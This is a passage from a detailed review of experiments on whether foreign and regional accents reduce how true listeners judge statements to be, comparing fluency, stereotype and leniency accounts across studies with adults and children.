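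The Italian experiment is less precise in another respect, because each participant heard only one kind of accent and some people give higher ratings than others. Lorenzoni and colleagues estimated the difference between accents for new statements at 0.15, with a standard error of 0.17, in the units of their statistical model. Judging by the spread of the ratings, one unit equals roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points on the six-point scale. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from a gain of 2% or 3% to a loss of 5% to 7%. This experiment has the best selection of speakers, but it cannot quite rule out a loss as large as the one reported in 2010.

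The Swiss survey was large enough that it probably would have detected a 5% loss. If each participant heard about a dozen statements in each accent, and the ratings varied about as much as elsewhere, a 5% difference would be about six times its standard error. As in Texas, though, this precision applies to a small set of voices. Podlipský and colleagues detected no difference, nor did Foucart and colleagues, but those results alone do not rule out a 5% loss.

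When both groups of adults in the German study are measured against the children, the non-native speakers are 0.34 cm ahead, with a standard error of about 0.23 cm. Their largest plausible loss is then only 0.1 cm, or about 1% of the line. If the children are not assumed to be a fair standard, the study does not rule out even a large loss.

Together, these results make it hard to believe that foreign accents generally lower speakers' ratings by 5% of the scale. Where a difference can be calculated, the estimates lie on both sides of zero rather than around 5%. A drop of 1% or 2% remains possible, because most of these experiments would probably have missed it. A drop of that size would also be consistent with the small 2010 experiment having overestimated a real effect. Souza and Markman suggest that the original result may have been a false positive, a difference that arose by chance.

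Nobody appears to have combined these experiments in a meta-analysis, which could settle whether a small loss of credibility remains. The most recent work addresses related questions. In *People leniently interpret sentences from second-language accented and language disordered speakers*, Chen, Chau and Schroeder (2026) repeated a study of how people interpret sentences, not whether they believe them. In *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak*, a Turkish thesis, Kuyucu (2025) compared standard and non-standard accents and found that listeners rated the non-standard speakers as more truthful.

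### Whether the accents were hard enough to understand

A defender of the fluency account can reply that the later researchers chose speakers who were too easy to understand. Barlow and colleagues make this point about their own null result, because the accent in their experiment did not reduce comprehension either.

The reply is strongest against the German study, which used clear, fluent recordings so that no rating would depend on a misheard word. The study did not measure how much effort the speech took to understand, although the foreign adults needed about a second longer per statement than the children. The reply also applies to Souza and Markman's second study, in which nobody rated how hard the voices were to understand.

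In the Italian experiment, a separate panel found the foreign speakers clearly harder to understand than the native ones, but the participants rated them almost as easy, at 5.07 against 5.30 out of 6. Lorenzoni and colleagues think the participants had adapted to the voices. However, the participants gave these ratings at the very end, after hearing the sentences for the third time. They may well have found the same sentences harder to understand the first time, when the difficulty could have affected their judgements of truth.

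Lorenzoni and colleagues doubt that adaptation can explain their null result. They argue that listeners in 2010 had more opportunity to get used to the accents, with 15 statements from each speaker, and still showed an effect. But each listener in 2010 heard only five statements from any one speaker. The Italian participants heard four from each, two of them twice, so they had a similar amount of practice with each voice. However, the greater variety of accents in Italy should have made it harder to carry that practice over from one speaker to the next.

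The Swiss survey is the hardest to reconcile with the reply. In a pilot test, German-speaking listeners rated every statement by the native speakers as fully intelligible, but only about half of those by the two English speakers. They understood all but a few words of most of the others. The two speakers' accents evidently made listening harder, and the survey had enough participants to detect a modest loss of belief. In Souza and Markman's price study, listeners also found the accents harder to understand, but this did not affect their judgements.

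The reply also has to be consistent with the first 2010 experiment, in which speakers with mild accents lost credibility too. The later null results therefore need another explanation, unless even the mildly accented speakers of 2010 were harder to follow than the foreign speakers in Texas, Italy and Switzerland. That remains possible, because nobody has played the different sets of recordings to the same listeners.

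## Experiments that make an accent easier to understand

An experimenter can play the same foreign-accented recordings to everyone and vary how much practice listeners have had with the accent. Differences between speakers, such as one sounding unusually hesitant or confident, then can't explain why listeners with more practice give different ratings from those with less. Practice should raise truth ratings under the fluency account but change them little under the stereotype account.

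### How quickly listeners adapt

This test works only if a little practice makes listening easier. Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo (2023), in *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, studied 112 students in Toronto. Each student heard 31 sentences from a native English speaker and 31 from a woman with a moderately strong Mandarin accent, all through white noise. Half the students heard the native speaker first. After each sentence, all the students typed what they had heard and rated how hard they had worked.

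Listening effort fell for whichever voice came first, probably partly because the students got used to the noise and the task. When the accented voice came second, it took more effort than the native voice at the start, but no more after about ten sentences. The students still understood fewer of its words, about 76% compared with 81% for the native voice.

Every five sentences, the students also rated the speaker's competence. Their ratings rose slightly with practice for both voices, by about 0.07 of a standard deviation for every ten sentences. Rovetti and colleagues conclude that practice raised the ratings only by making the speech clearer and less tiring, but their estimates don't rule out other causes. In one analysis, clearer speech accounted for 0.03 of the rise, and in another, lower effort accounted for 0.02. Each analysis left 0.04 unexplained. That remainder was not statistically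 significant, but it could be real, for instance if people come to think better of a familiar voice. The students rated the two speakers about equally competent overall, but the study used only one speaker for each accent, so this result may not apply to other speakers.

Researchers disagree about whether practice also makes listeners faster. Rovetti and colleagues cite an early experiment in which people initially took longer to process Chinese- and Spanish-accented English, but this delay disappeared after fewer than five sentences. *Regional and foreign accent processing in English* (Floccia, Butler and colleagues, 2009) found that practice improved intelligibility but not reaction times. If this is right, practice may reduce mishearing without removing all the extra effort.

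Practice with one speaker reliably helps people understand that speaker. It helps less consistently with other speakers who have the same accent, according to *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* (Aoki and Zellou, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, hearing one Mandarin-accented speaker helped listeners understand another who spoke casually, but made no difference when the new speaker talked as if to someone hard of hearing.

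### Stories in a Polish accent

*Exposing individuals to foreign accent increases their trust in what nonnative speakers say* (Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021) tested whether practice listening to an accent also makes people more likely to believe its speakers. Lev-Ari said in a talk that the study was Boduch-Grabka's master's thesis in forensic psychology. They had planned to recruit police staff, but the pandemic made that impossible, so they recruited members of the public. The materials still included witness statements, such as a woman's report of a burglary at her home.

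The 220 participants, all native English speakers, first spent about ten minutes listening to eight stories averaging 179 words, each read by a different person. The researchers randomly assigned participants to hear either Polish or British speakers, and the stories were the same except for the characters' names. Everyone then rated 50 trivia statements from 0 (false) to 100 (true), half read by Polish speakers and half by British speakers. Finally, they typed out eight sentences spoken in a Polish accent, and the researchers counted how many of the 60 main words they got right.

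Barlow and colleagues later calculated the averages from the original data. After hearing the British stories, participants gave British-accented statements 60.48 points and Polish-accented ones 38.23, a gap of 22.25. After the Polish stories, the averages were 57.96 and 43.77, a gap of 14.19. Participants who had heard the Polish stories also transcribed more of the Polish-accented words than those who had heard the British stories (51.71 against 35.99).

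Practice narrowed the gap by about 8 points, as the fluency account predicts. About 5.5 points came from higher ratings for the Polish speakers, and the other 2.5 came from lower ratings for the British speakers. The fluency account doesn't explain the lower British ratings, though a difference of that size may be due to chance.

Belief might also rise after Polish stories because hearing from several Polish victims of crime makes listeners more sympathetic to Poles in general. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari therefore used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of practice came through better understanding of the accent. The analysis tests whether practice improved understanding, and whether people who understood more also believed more. It then tests whether practice still affected ratings among people who understood equally well. If it made hardly any difference, better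 understanding can account for most of the effect.

Grabka and Lev-Ari's conference abstract on the experiment, *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, puts the share at 90.1% of the improvement due to practice, or roughly 5 of the 5.5 points. Most of the original 22-point gap remains unexplained. Lev-Ari suggests that longer practice might have reduced the gap further. She also says that the study did not try to control for prejudice, which might account for some of the remaining gap.

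The mediation analysis is also weaker evidence than the random assignment, because chance determined who heard the Polish stories but not who was good at understanding the accent. People who are well disposed towards Poles might both transcribe more carefully and give higher truth ratings, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the higher ratings to better understanding. The transcription test also came last, so it could not measure how well participants had understood the statements when they rated them.

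Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari acknowledged another flaw in the test. Its eight sentences came from the Polish recordings of the stories, so one group had already heard those exact recordings, while the other had heard the same sentences only in British voices. Some of the 16-word advantage may come from remembering the recordings rather than from any skill with Polish accents.

All three tasks also used the same 16 speakers, eight Polish and eight British, so participants may have got used to those voices rather than to the accent. This hardly matters for the fluency account, because a familiar voice should also be easier to follow. It matters more for the practical advice in *Why people trust accents that match their own, even when they shouldn’t*, where Lev-Ari draws on the study to suggest that more diverse environments could reduce bias by giving people practice with foreign accents. For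 that to work, the benefit would have to extend to speakers they have not heard before.

### A gap four times as large as in 2010

In the first 2010 experiment, accented statements were rated lower by about 5% of the scale. The gap in 2021 was 22%, as recalculated by Barlow and colleagues. Grabka and Lev-Ari's abstract gives almost the same figure, 22.26 points, so the recalculation did not introduce an error. If ratings varied about as much as in the German study of 2024, the 2021 gap was 0.8 or 0.9 of a standard deviation, more than twice the estimated effect of repeating a statement.

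The ratings also followed a different pattern. In 2010, ratings of the accented statements averaged close to the middle of the line, as expected if listeners were guessing. In the talk, Lev-Ari describes a graph in which ratings clustered around 10 or 15 out of 100 for Polish speakers and around 70 or 80 for British speakers. Many listeners apparently felt fairly sure that the Polish speakers' statements were false, although half were true and many came from the earlier research.

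Listening effort alone seems unlikely to explain this. When hard-to-read colours had any effect, they left readers guessing at about chance, and a listener who misses a word has no reason to be confident that the statement is false. The stereotype account seems to fit better. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people evaluate statements by victims and witnesses, and that they might hear several Polish speakers because Poles were the largest foreign-born group in the UK. Participants therefore knew where the speakers came from, unlike those in 2010, and had some reason to think about the speakers' honesty.

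### The repeat

Barlow and colleagues repeated the experiment online in November 2022 with the original recordings. They preregistered it, putting their plan on record beforehand. They excluded four of the 222 participants for failing attention checks and two for technical problems. The remaining 216 rated the two accents almost identically, whichever stories they had heard.

| Study and stories heard | British-accented statements | Polish-accented statements | Gap | Words transcribed, of 60 |
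|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, British stories | 60.48 | 38.23 | 22.25 | 35.99 |
| 2021, Polish stories | 57.96 | 43.77 | 14.19 | 51.71 |
| Repeat, British stories | 53.20 to 54.83 | 53.20 to 54.83 | At most 1.63 | 50.47 |
| Repeat, Polish stories | 53.20 to 54.83 | 53.20 to 54.83 | At most 1.63 | 50.10 |

Barlow and colleagues' statistical model implies a difference between the accents of about 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Their repeat therefore rules out anything close to the original gap of 22 points, but cannot quite exclude a loss of 5%, the size reported in 2010. It also provides little evidence on whether practice can restore lost belief, because these listeners showed no measurable loss.

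The two studies recruited participants differently. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari recruited through contacts, mailing lists and social media, and many of their participants worked in the public sector, for example in the police. Barlow and colleagues used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and did not look for public-sector workers. Barlow and colleagues don't know what share of the original participants had such jobs, so they can't tell how much this difference mattered.

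The original study also excluded anyone with Polish friends or relatives. The repeat asked only which ethnic group was most common in a person's social circle, so it may have included some people with a Polish friend. Barlow and colleagues then tried stricter rules, removing anyone who had studied Polish, whose circle was not mainly British, or who took more than 40 minutes. The results were the same for the 189 people who remained.

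They also considered whether their participants had used too little of the scale, since the original instructions might have encouraged people to use all of it. Adjusting for how widely each person's ratings were spread made no difference.

The most informative difference is in the transcription scores. After British stories, the original participants got only 60% of the Polish-accented words right, while those in the repeat got 84%. Barlow and colleagues, who ran the repeat, accepted only exact matches, which should have lowered their scores, so scoring does not explain the gap. They suggest that their participants had heard more accents in daily life. The repeat also required headphones and a sound check, which may have helped. In Rovetti and colleagues' experiment, headphone users understood 10 to 12 percentage points more of the words than loudspeaker users, although those listeners heard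 the words in noise.

The low original score is also odd because even the participants who heard British stories had listened to 25 trivia statements from Polish speakers before the transcription test. The students in Rovetti and colleagues' experiment needed about ten sentences to adapt to a single voice. Adapting to eight voices may take longer, but 25 statements should have given the British-story group a good start, and it still missed 40% of the words.

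### What the bias questionnaire could show

Barlow and colleagues added a questionnaire to test whether prejudice affected belief separately from effort. At the end of the session, participants rated their agreement with six statements, including that Polish migrants take jobs from English people and that English people are more educated. Those who agreed more with the stereotypes gave lower truth ratings to both British and Polish speakers. They seem to have been more sceptical in general, or to have used the scale differently.

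This counts against the idea that openly held views about Poles led people to doubt them. But the questionnaire was a rough measure. None of its statements concerned honesty, and one of the stereotypes, that Polish migrants have a stronger work ethic, was flattering. People can also hide views they think unacceptable, and a questionnaire about opinions may not detect an automatic reaction to a foreign voice.

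The absence of any loss is more informative, because participants in the repeat read much the same introduction about witnesses and Polish speakers and so had a similar opportunity to apply a stereotype. If the introduction had caused the 22-point gap in 2021, some gap should have appeared again, unless attitudes had changed or the original participants held unusually negative views. Barlow and colleagues say that Brexit, the pandemic and changes in migration may have affected the results.

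### Whether the fluency account survives

FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust* lists the repeat as a failed replication. Barlow and colleagues agree that the loss of belief may not be robust, but say their results are compatible with the fluency account. They argue that the accent did not make the speech harder for these listeners to understand, in which case the account predicts no loss.

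The reasoning is valid, but their experiment doesn't establish the premise. The transcription test contained only Polish-accented sentences, so it shows that the two groups of listeners understood Polish-accented English equally well, not that they found it as easy as British English. Without transcriptions of British speech for comparison, nobody can tell whether the missing 16% of words was due to the accent or to typing errors and lapses of memory. Even a perfect score would not rule out that listeners had to make more effort to understand the accent.

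Comparing the two studies' transcription scores also raises a problem for the fluency account. The original participants who had heard Polish stories got 86% of the words right, almost the same as both groups in the repeat. Yet they rated Polish-accented statements 14 points lower than British ones, and the participants in the repeat did not. Something other than comprehension must have produced most of the original gap. The fluency account might still explain the 5.5 points that practice restored, but that improvement has not reappeared either.

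Barlow and colleagues report that individual listeners' transcription scores did not predict their belief in the Polish-accented statements. The reported statistics imply that scores in the repeat had a standard deviation of about 8 words, so some people understood the accent much better than others. In the original study, an improvement of 16 words went with a rise of 5.5 points in belief. At that rate, a difference of 8 words would correspond to nearly 3 points, which a sample of 216 would probably reveal.

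Defenders of the fluency account can still object that transcription is a poor measure of effort, and Rovetti and colleagues' results support them. But no result could count against the account if researchers accept a loss of belief as evidence for it and explain every null result by saying that the speech must have been easy. To test it, they would have to measure the effort of listening to both accents and decide in advance how large a difference should lower belief.

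If an unfamiliar accent becomes much easier to understand within ten or twenty sentences, any loss of belief caused by the effort of listening should be greatest for the first few statements and then fade, especially among people who have had no practice. A lasting dislike of foreign speakers would not produce that pattern. Barlow and colleagues controlled for the order of the statements in their model but do not report whether the effect of accent changed during the task. They have published their data, so other researchers could check.

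## Unfamiliar dialects, and written statements labelled as a foreigner's

Practice makes an accent easier to follow, but the speaker still sounds foreign. Researchers have found other ways to separate the effect of hard-to-follow speech from the effect of a speaker being foreign. Some use native speakers from distant regions, who sound unfamiliar without being foreign. Others put a foreigner's name on a written sentence, which doesn't make the sentence harder to read. Some experiments with children add noise to native voices, which makes them harder to follow but not foreign.

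### Native speakers from far away

Frances, Costa and Baus (2018), in *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility*, played Spanish trivia to students in Barcelona. Ten of the 20 speakers had the local accent, and the other ten came from Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Cuba and Peru. The students rated accent strength at about 7 out of 9 for the Latin Americans and about 2 for the local speakers, so they could hear who came from elsewhere. They found both groups easy to understand (7.86 and 8.01 out of 9).

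Twenty-five students rated 60 statements from 1 (false) to 9 (true). The researchers had made half of them false by swapping the last words of two true ones. For example, "tomatoes" became "potatoes" in a statement about what the French called apples of love. True statements averaged 5.14 in a local accent and 5.09 in a Latin American one, and false statements averaged 4.80 and 4.78 respectively. By the researchers' estimates, the Latin American accent could plausibly lower ratings by at most a little under 5% of the scale, though this treats the 20 voices as fixed rather than as a sample of speakers.

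In a further experiment, another 25 students heard all 60 statements, then read 60 on a screen and rated those, so the accent was present only when they first met each claim. Half of the written statements were exact repeats, and half had a different last word. The repeats scored about 1.8 points higher, or 22% of the scale, nearly twice the gain from repetition in the Italian experiment described earlier. The difference is probably so large because each "new" statement contradicted something the students had just heard, so their ratings partly reflect how far they had accepted the speaker's version. Repeats scored 2.03 points higher after a local voice and 1.62 higher after a Latin American one. The difference between the voices was not significant, but 25 people are too few to rule out a real difference of that size.

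These results fit all three accounts. The accents were easy to follow, so the fluency account predicts no loss of credibility. The researchers had chosen accents with fairly high prestige, so the stereotype account predicts none either. The third account, leniency towards non-native speakers, doesn't apply because these speakers were native. The experiments do count against a simpler possible explanation for the 2010 losses, that listeners find anyone from outside their own group less credible.

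Frances and colleagues also found that statements in stronger accents seemed slightly truer (a correlation of 0.29 across the 60 statements). *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility* cites this as a sign of bias in favour of non-standard accents. The evidence is weak, because the Latin American speakers' statements did not seem truer overall than the local speakers', and the correlation did not reappear when students judged the statements in writing.

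*Do non-native and unfamiliar accents sound less credible?* (Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax, 2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar accents in French, both native and foreign. If unfamiliar sounds lower belief by making speech harder to follow, an unfamiliar native accent should reduce credibility too. If foreignness itself lowers belief, even a familiar foreign accent should reduce it. Native listeners did not rate the foreign-accented statements as less truthful than the native ones. The study appeared in a journal for studies that find no effect. Such journals help offset other journals' preference for positive findings, but they also select studies by their results.

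### Holiday stories in Turkish

Trivia gives listeners little reason to think about the speaker's honesty. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Kuyucu, 2025), the Turkish thesis mentioned earlier, used personal anecdotes instead. Research assistants wrote the anecdotes, but the 137 participants believed they were hearing people describe something interesting that had happened to them the previous summer. They rated each story from 1 ("definitely a lie") to 7 ("definitely true").

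Each participant heard eight speakers, a man and a woman for each of four kinds of speech: Italian-accented Turkish, Eastern Anatolian-accented Turkish, standard Istanbul Turkish, and standard Istanbul Turkish heard through faint noise. Listeners in a pilot study had rated Eastern Anatolian speech low in status. They had seldom recognised foreign accents, so each speaker had a name that matched the accent, such as Franco or Maria for the Italians.

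Listeners rated the Italian and Eastern Anatolian speakers as more truthful than the standard speakers, by 0.39 points or 6.5% of the scale. Dividing the speakers into standard and non-standard predicted the ratings better than dividing them by status or by ease of listening. The fluency account predicts the opposite result, since the non-standard speakers were harder to follow than the clear standard speakers. The stereotype account also predicts the opposite, at least for the Eastern Anatolian speakers, whom listeners rated as less competent than the rest.

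Kuyucu argues that non-standard speakers had the advantage because they seemed warmer, and warmth matters more than competence when someone tells a personal story. *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), a conference abstract on the same 137 people, also attributes the advantage to warmth. The thesis's figures don't support this. Standard speakers scored 0.25 points lower on warmth, and each point of warmth went with 0.40 points of truthfulness, which gives non-standard speakers an advantage of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 points. But standard speakers scored 0.31 points higher on competence, and each point of competence went with 0.32 points of truthfulness, which takes away 0.31 × 0.32 = 0.10 points. The two effects cancel out, leaving the whole advantage of about a third of a point unexplained.

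The stories may explain the difference. Each speaker apparently told only one, so the study compares four stories in standard Turkish with four others. Kuyucu had tested stories in the pilot study and dropped the two least believable, but two speakers then recorded replacements. If one or two of the standard speakers told slightly less plausible holiday stories, that could produce the whole difference. The statistical model did not allow for differences between stories or speakers.

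An earlier study that Kuyucu describes had the opposite result. Turkish listeners found science news less plausible from a speaker with an Eastern Anatolian accent than from one with a standard accent. Listeners may value competence in a newsreader and warmth in a storyteller, but nobody has tested both kinds of message in one experiment. So far, the two results show only that a regional accent can be associated with either more or less belief.

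### Forgiving awkward wording

Written sentences allow a cleaner test of the effect of a speaker's foreignness than recordings. Fairchild and Papafragou (2018), in *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, asked 114 Americans to read short descriptions of two students. Emma had moved from Boston and had a strong Boston accent, while Yuqi had moved from China and had a strong Chinese accent. Participants then read sentences supposedly spoken by one of the students and rated how much sense each sentence made, from 1 to 5.

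The key sentences, such as "Some dogs are mammals", were true but gave too little information. Most people take "some" to mean "not all", so the sentence sounds wrong. These sentences had an average rating of 3.02 when they came from Yuqi and 2.85 when they came from Emma. The speaker made no significant difference for ordinary true sentences or for plainly false ones, such as a claim that all women are doctors, so participants were not accepting whatever a foreigner said. A separate group had judged the two women equally knowledgeable about the topics, and participants' opinions of Chinese Americans did not predict their ratings.

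A second experiment, with 180 people, added Peiyao, who had also come from China but had "no Chinese accent whatsoever". The under-informative sentences received average ratings of 2.86 for Yuqi, 2.73 for Peiyao and 2.66 for Emma. Peiyao's ratings did not differ significantly from Emma's, but Yuqi's were higher than both. Readers apparently made allowances for someone whose English they assumed to be limited, rather than for anyone from China.

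Fairchild and Papafragou also report that the people who were hardest on Emma were the most forgiving towards Yuqi. They infer that readers who think most about a speaker's choice of words are also the most sensitive to who is speaking. However, they measured forgiveness as each person's rating of Yuqi minus their rating of Emma. Anyone who happened to give Emma unusually low marks would appear forgiving even with no special attitude to Yuqi, so chance variation alone could produce much of this pattern.

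Listeners make similar allowances for speech. In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) played people sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter", then asked whether the daughter had received anything. Listeners who took the words literally would answer "no", while those who assumed the speaker had left out "to" would answer "yes". Two men recorded every sentence both with and without a foreign accent, which avoided the usual problem of comparing different voices. About 57% of answers for this type of sentence were literal when the speaker had no accent, compared with only about 37% when he had one.

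Gibson and colleagues explain this with a model in which listeners consider how likely anyone is to mean a given sentence and how likely a slip is to turn that sentence into the one they heard. The probability of each possible meaning is proportional to the product of the two. Suppose people mean the sensible version 200 times as often as the absurd one, and a native speaker drops "to" once in 400 such sentences. The odds that a native speaker meant the sensible version are then 200 × 1/400, or 1 to 2. If a non-native speaker drops it once in 100, the odds become 200 × 1/100, or 2 to 1. The odds differ only because the listener expects the non-native speaker to make more mistakes.

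The model also predicts when listeners should stop making allowances. "The ball kicked the girl" needs two changes to make sense, and listeners took such sentences literally more than 90% of the time in either accent. Gibson and colleagues repeated their experiments with the accented speaker also saying some sensible sentences. The effect was smaller but still present, as listeners gave literal answers 52% of the time without an accent and 44% with one. FORRT, in its entry *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, lists the 2026 repeat by Chen, Chau and Schroeder as successful and notes that it extended the effect to speakers with language disorders. Those findings and the ratings of Peiyao suggest that people respond to the mistakes they expect, whether or not the speaker is foreign.

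None of this directly concerns belief, because someone who decides that a speaker meant "to the daughter" has interpreted the sentence, not judged whether it is true. Trivia statements such as "Ants don't sleep" also contain no obvious slip to forgive. A listener who expects slips might even believe a surprising claim less, assuming that the speaker meant something else.

### Believing a foreigner's facts

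In *Pragmatic and knowledge range lenience towards foreigners*, Lorenzoni, Pagliarini and colleagues (2022) first repeated the under-informative test with 244 Italians and found a small difference in the same direction (2.55 for a Moldovan student, 2.49 for an Italian one). They then showed 239 people sentences about obscure facts, such as the capital of Botswana, and asked how much sense the sentences made. The averages were 2.99 for the Moldovan and 2.95 for the Italian.

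In their last study, 115 participants rated how true sentences were on a scale from 1 to 100. With each sentence, they saw the face and flag of either Claudia, an Italian, or Adelë, a Lithuanian, and they had up to seven seconds to answer. The researchers varied which woman had supposedly said which sentence, and which face belonged to which woman. Obscure statements averaged 50.19 when they came from Adelë and 48.68 when they came from Claudia. The difference was about 1.5% of the scale, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 2.5%.

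Of the three accounts, only leniency predicts a gain from a written label. Lorenzoni and colleagues think the gain arises because readers assume a foreigner may know things they don't. Participants also found Adelë slightly more trustworthy and pleasant than Claudia. But those who preferred Adelë most strongly did not believe her statements more, so liking her does not seem to explain the gain.

The averages may instead mean that participants were a little less sure of anything a foreigner said, not more inclined to believe it. The average rating for obvious truths fell from 94.94 for Claudia to 94.08 for Adelë, while the average for obvious falsehoods rose from 4.94 to 5.39. The average for obscure statements was just below the middle of the scale for Claudia and closer to it for Adelë. All three averages also moved slightly towards the middle for the Moldovan student in the previous study.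 Researchers could test the two interpretations by looking at obscure statements that people found fairly plausible when they came from Claudia. These statements should score even higher under Adelë's name if readers trust a foreigner's knowledge, but lower if readers are merely less sure.

Claudia was also an unusual native speaker, described as having a Roman accent so strong that her classmates in Padua often made fun of her. Adelë's classmates made fun of her too, but some of the difference in results could come from participants' opinions of Romans. Both women were described as very good at their studies, which may have kept participants from applying an unflattering stereotype to the foreigner. Each study also had only one foreigner and one Italian, so it has the same weakness as an accent experiment with one voice per accent.

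Lorenzoni and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment that found no significant difference in truth ratings between written statements attributed to native and foreign speakers. Participants first watched short videos of the four supposed sources, so they had heard the accents, unlike Lorenzoni and colleagues' participants, who had only read about them. The evidence for a gain in belief therefore comes from a single study of truth ratings, supported by slightly higher ratings for how much sense the sentences made.

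### Children, noise and messengers

Background noise did not change adults' truth ratings in Souza and Markman's experiments, but it seems to affect children's choices. In *The medium helps the message* (Bernard, Proust and Clément, 2014), French children watched an on-screen story about a hidden object. One character said it was in the orange box and another said it was in the pink box. Both were native speakers, but one recording had a louder rushing sound behind it. Five-year-olds chose the box named in the clearer recording 65% of the time and four-year-olds 59%, while three-year-olds chose at about chance (44%).

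A second experiment, with 78 other children, showed that mishearing could not fully explain the earlier result. Both characters said "The dog went over there" but pointed in different directions. The four- and five-year-olds still followed the clearer voice 62% or 63% of the time, though they showed no preference for that character when asked whom they liked better. The three-year-olds again chose at chance, which may be because children of that age could not reliably tell the clear recordings from the noisy ones in a separate test. They responded equally fast to both, whereas older children took about a tenth to a fifth of a second longer to respond to the noisy ones.

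These results are among the best evidence for the fluency account, because nothing about either speaker could have given the children a reason for distrust. Children may have reacted to noise when adults did not because the two groups had different tasks. The children had to choose between two conflicting claims with no other information, so even a slight leaning could determine their choice. The adults rated one claim at a time and could give ratings near the middle of the scale. Nobody has yet given adults the children's task with the same recordings, so the difference could also be due to age.

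Avarino, Thorburn and White (2021), in *Broken Telephone*, adapted the 2010 experiment for 64 six-year-olds in Canada. A girl called Emily telephoned two friends, but the children heard only white noise. Each friend then repeated what Emily had supposedly said. For example, the friend with a local accent said that a big bird is called a "toma", and the friend with a Chinese accent said that it is called a "modi". The children chose the local speaker's version as true 63% of the time. They said they understood her better 67% of the time, but liked her better only 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

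Children who found the local speaker easier to understand were much more likely to believe her (a correlation of 0.70), while liking was unrelated to belief. Avarino and colleagues conclude that ease of processing affects children's trust. But the truth question always came first, so some children may have said they understood a speaker better because they had just chosen her answer.

The messenger's role also differed from the 2010 study, where the speakers read from a script and their understanding of English hardly mattered. Here, Emily's friends had to hear her correctly over a bad line, so a child could reasonably suspect that a non-native speaker had misheard. The children thought the local speaker had understood Emily better 62% of the time, and this also predicted which version they believed, though less strongly than how easily they themselves understood the speakers. Because the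 words were made up, a child who heard "modi" in an unfamiliar accent also couldn't be sure that "modi" was the word, and may have chosen the other version for that reason alone.

### Whether leniency and difficulty could cancel out

No single account explains all these results.

| Result | Fluency account | Stereotype account | Leniency account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances and colleagues: no loss for Latin American accents | Fits, since the accents were easy to follow | Fits, since the accents were fairly prestigious | Fits, since the speakers were native |
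| Wetzel and colleagues: no loss for foreign accents of French | Fits only if the accents were easy to follow | Fits only if listeners respected the speakers' groups | Fits |
| Kuyucu: non-standard speakers more truthful | Does not fit | Does not fit, at least for Eastern Anatolians | Could explain the Italians only |
| Fairchild and Papafragou: awkward wording forgiven | Predicts no change | Does not fit | Fits, for wording |
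| Lorenzoni and colleagues: slight gain for a foreigner's written facts | Predicts no change | Does not fit | Fits, though readers may only be less sure |
| Bernard and colleagues: children follow the clearer native voice | Fits | No prediction | No prediction |
| Avarino and colleagues: children believe the local messenger | Fits | Fits partly, since children liked both speakers equally | Does not fit |

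Leniency towards foreigners could be hiding a real loss of credibility from difficult accents in the experiments on spoken trivia, and the written studies make it possible to estimate the size of that loss. In the Italian experiment by Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), new statements scored 1.6% of the scale lower in a foreign accent. If a foreign identity raises scores by 1.5% in speech, as it did in writing, the difficulty of the accents would have lowered them by about 3%. The spoken result is too imprecise for this to be more than an illustration. Still, a gain of 1.5% can hide only a small loss. Leniency would have to be more than three times as strong in speech as the written study found to cancel a loss of 5%.

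The messenger instruction should also affect the two kinds of leniency differently. If listeners believe a foreigner because the foreigner may know unfamiliar facts, that reason disappears once they learn that someone else wrote the statements. Studies with a messenger instruction should then show the full loss of credibility from processing difficulty, and studies without one should show a smaller loss. Lev-Ari and Keysar gave the instruction and found a loss, while Souza and Markman do not describe such an instruction and found no loss. These results fit the prediction, but the two studies differ in many other ways, including the speakers and the scale.

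A direct test would play the same recordings to all listeners, telling half that the speakers were sharing their own knowledge and the other half that they were reading a script. Recording each person with and without an accent, as Gibson and colleagues did, would also keep the voice constant. Comparing written versions of the same statements with and without a foreigner's name would then show the effect of foreignness alone.

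### Errors and dialect grammar in writing

The experiments with written labels changed only who had supposedly produced a sentence. Adelë's Italian was as correct as Claudia's, and Yuqi's sentences contained nothing that Emma's did not. The results therefore apply to readers who know that a correct text comes from a foreigner. They do not show how readers who know nothing about the writer respond to a missing article, an odd preposition or a regional verb form. The studies of regional accents do not test this either, because their speakers read prepared sentences and differed only in pronunciation.

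Some experiments have varied the number of errors, but they measured understanding, not belief. Gibson and colleagues describe an earlier written study in which the sentences around the test sentences contained misspellings and missing or misplaced words. Readers who met many errors were more likely to interpret an absurd sentence as a sensible one. They apparently inferred the writer's error rate from the text alone, much as listeners infer a speaker's from an accent.

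Fairchild and Papafragou describe a study of how Dutch listeners' brains responded to errors by native speakers and speakers with a Turkish accent. A mistake in grammatical gender normally produces a characteristic electrical response in the brain about 600 milliseconds later. Listeners showed this response when a native speaker made the mistake, but not when a speaker with a Turkish accent did. A word that made no sense, such as "evening" in a sentence about putting a thick evening on the bed, produced the usual response to nonsense in either accent. Listeners seem to expect faulty grammar from a non-native speaker, but not faulty meaning. If readers react the same way, a grammatical error might reduce a claim's credibility less when they know the writer is using a second language.

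No experiment described here has tested that by asking people how true a claim seems with and without the error. The three accounts predict different results. If ease of reading matters and the error slows readers down, "Butterflies does not see grey" should seem less true than the correct version, whoever wrote it. If stereotypes matter, the loss of credibility should depend on the kind of person the error brings to mind. If readers are lenient, naming a non-native writer should remove at least part of that loss. An experimenter could test all three accounts by showing people correct and faulty versions of the same statements, each with a native writer's name, a foreign writer's name or no name.

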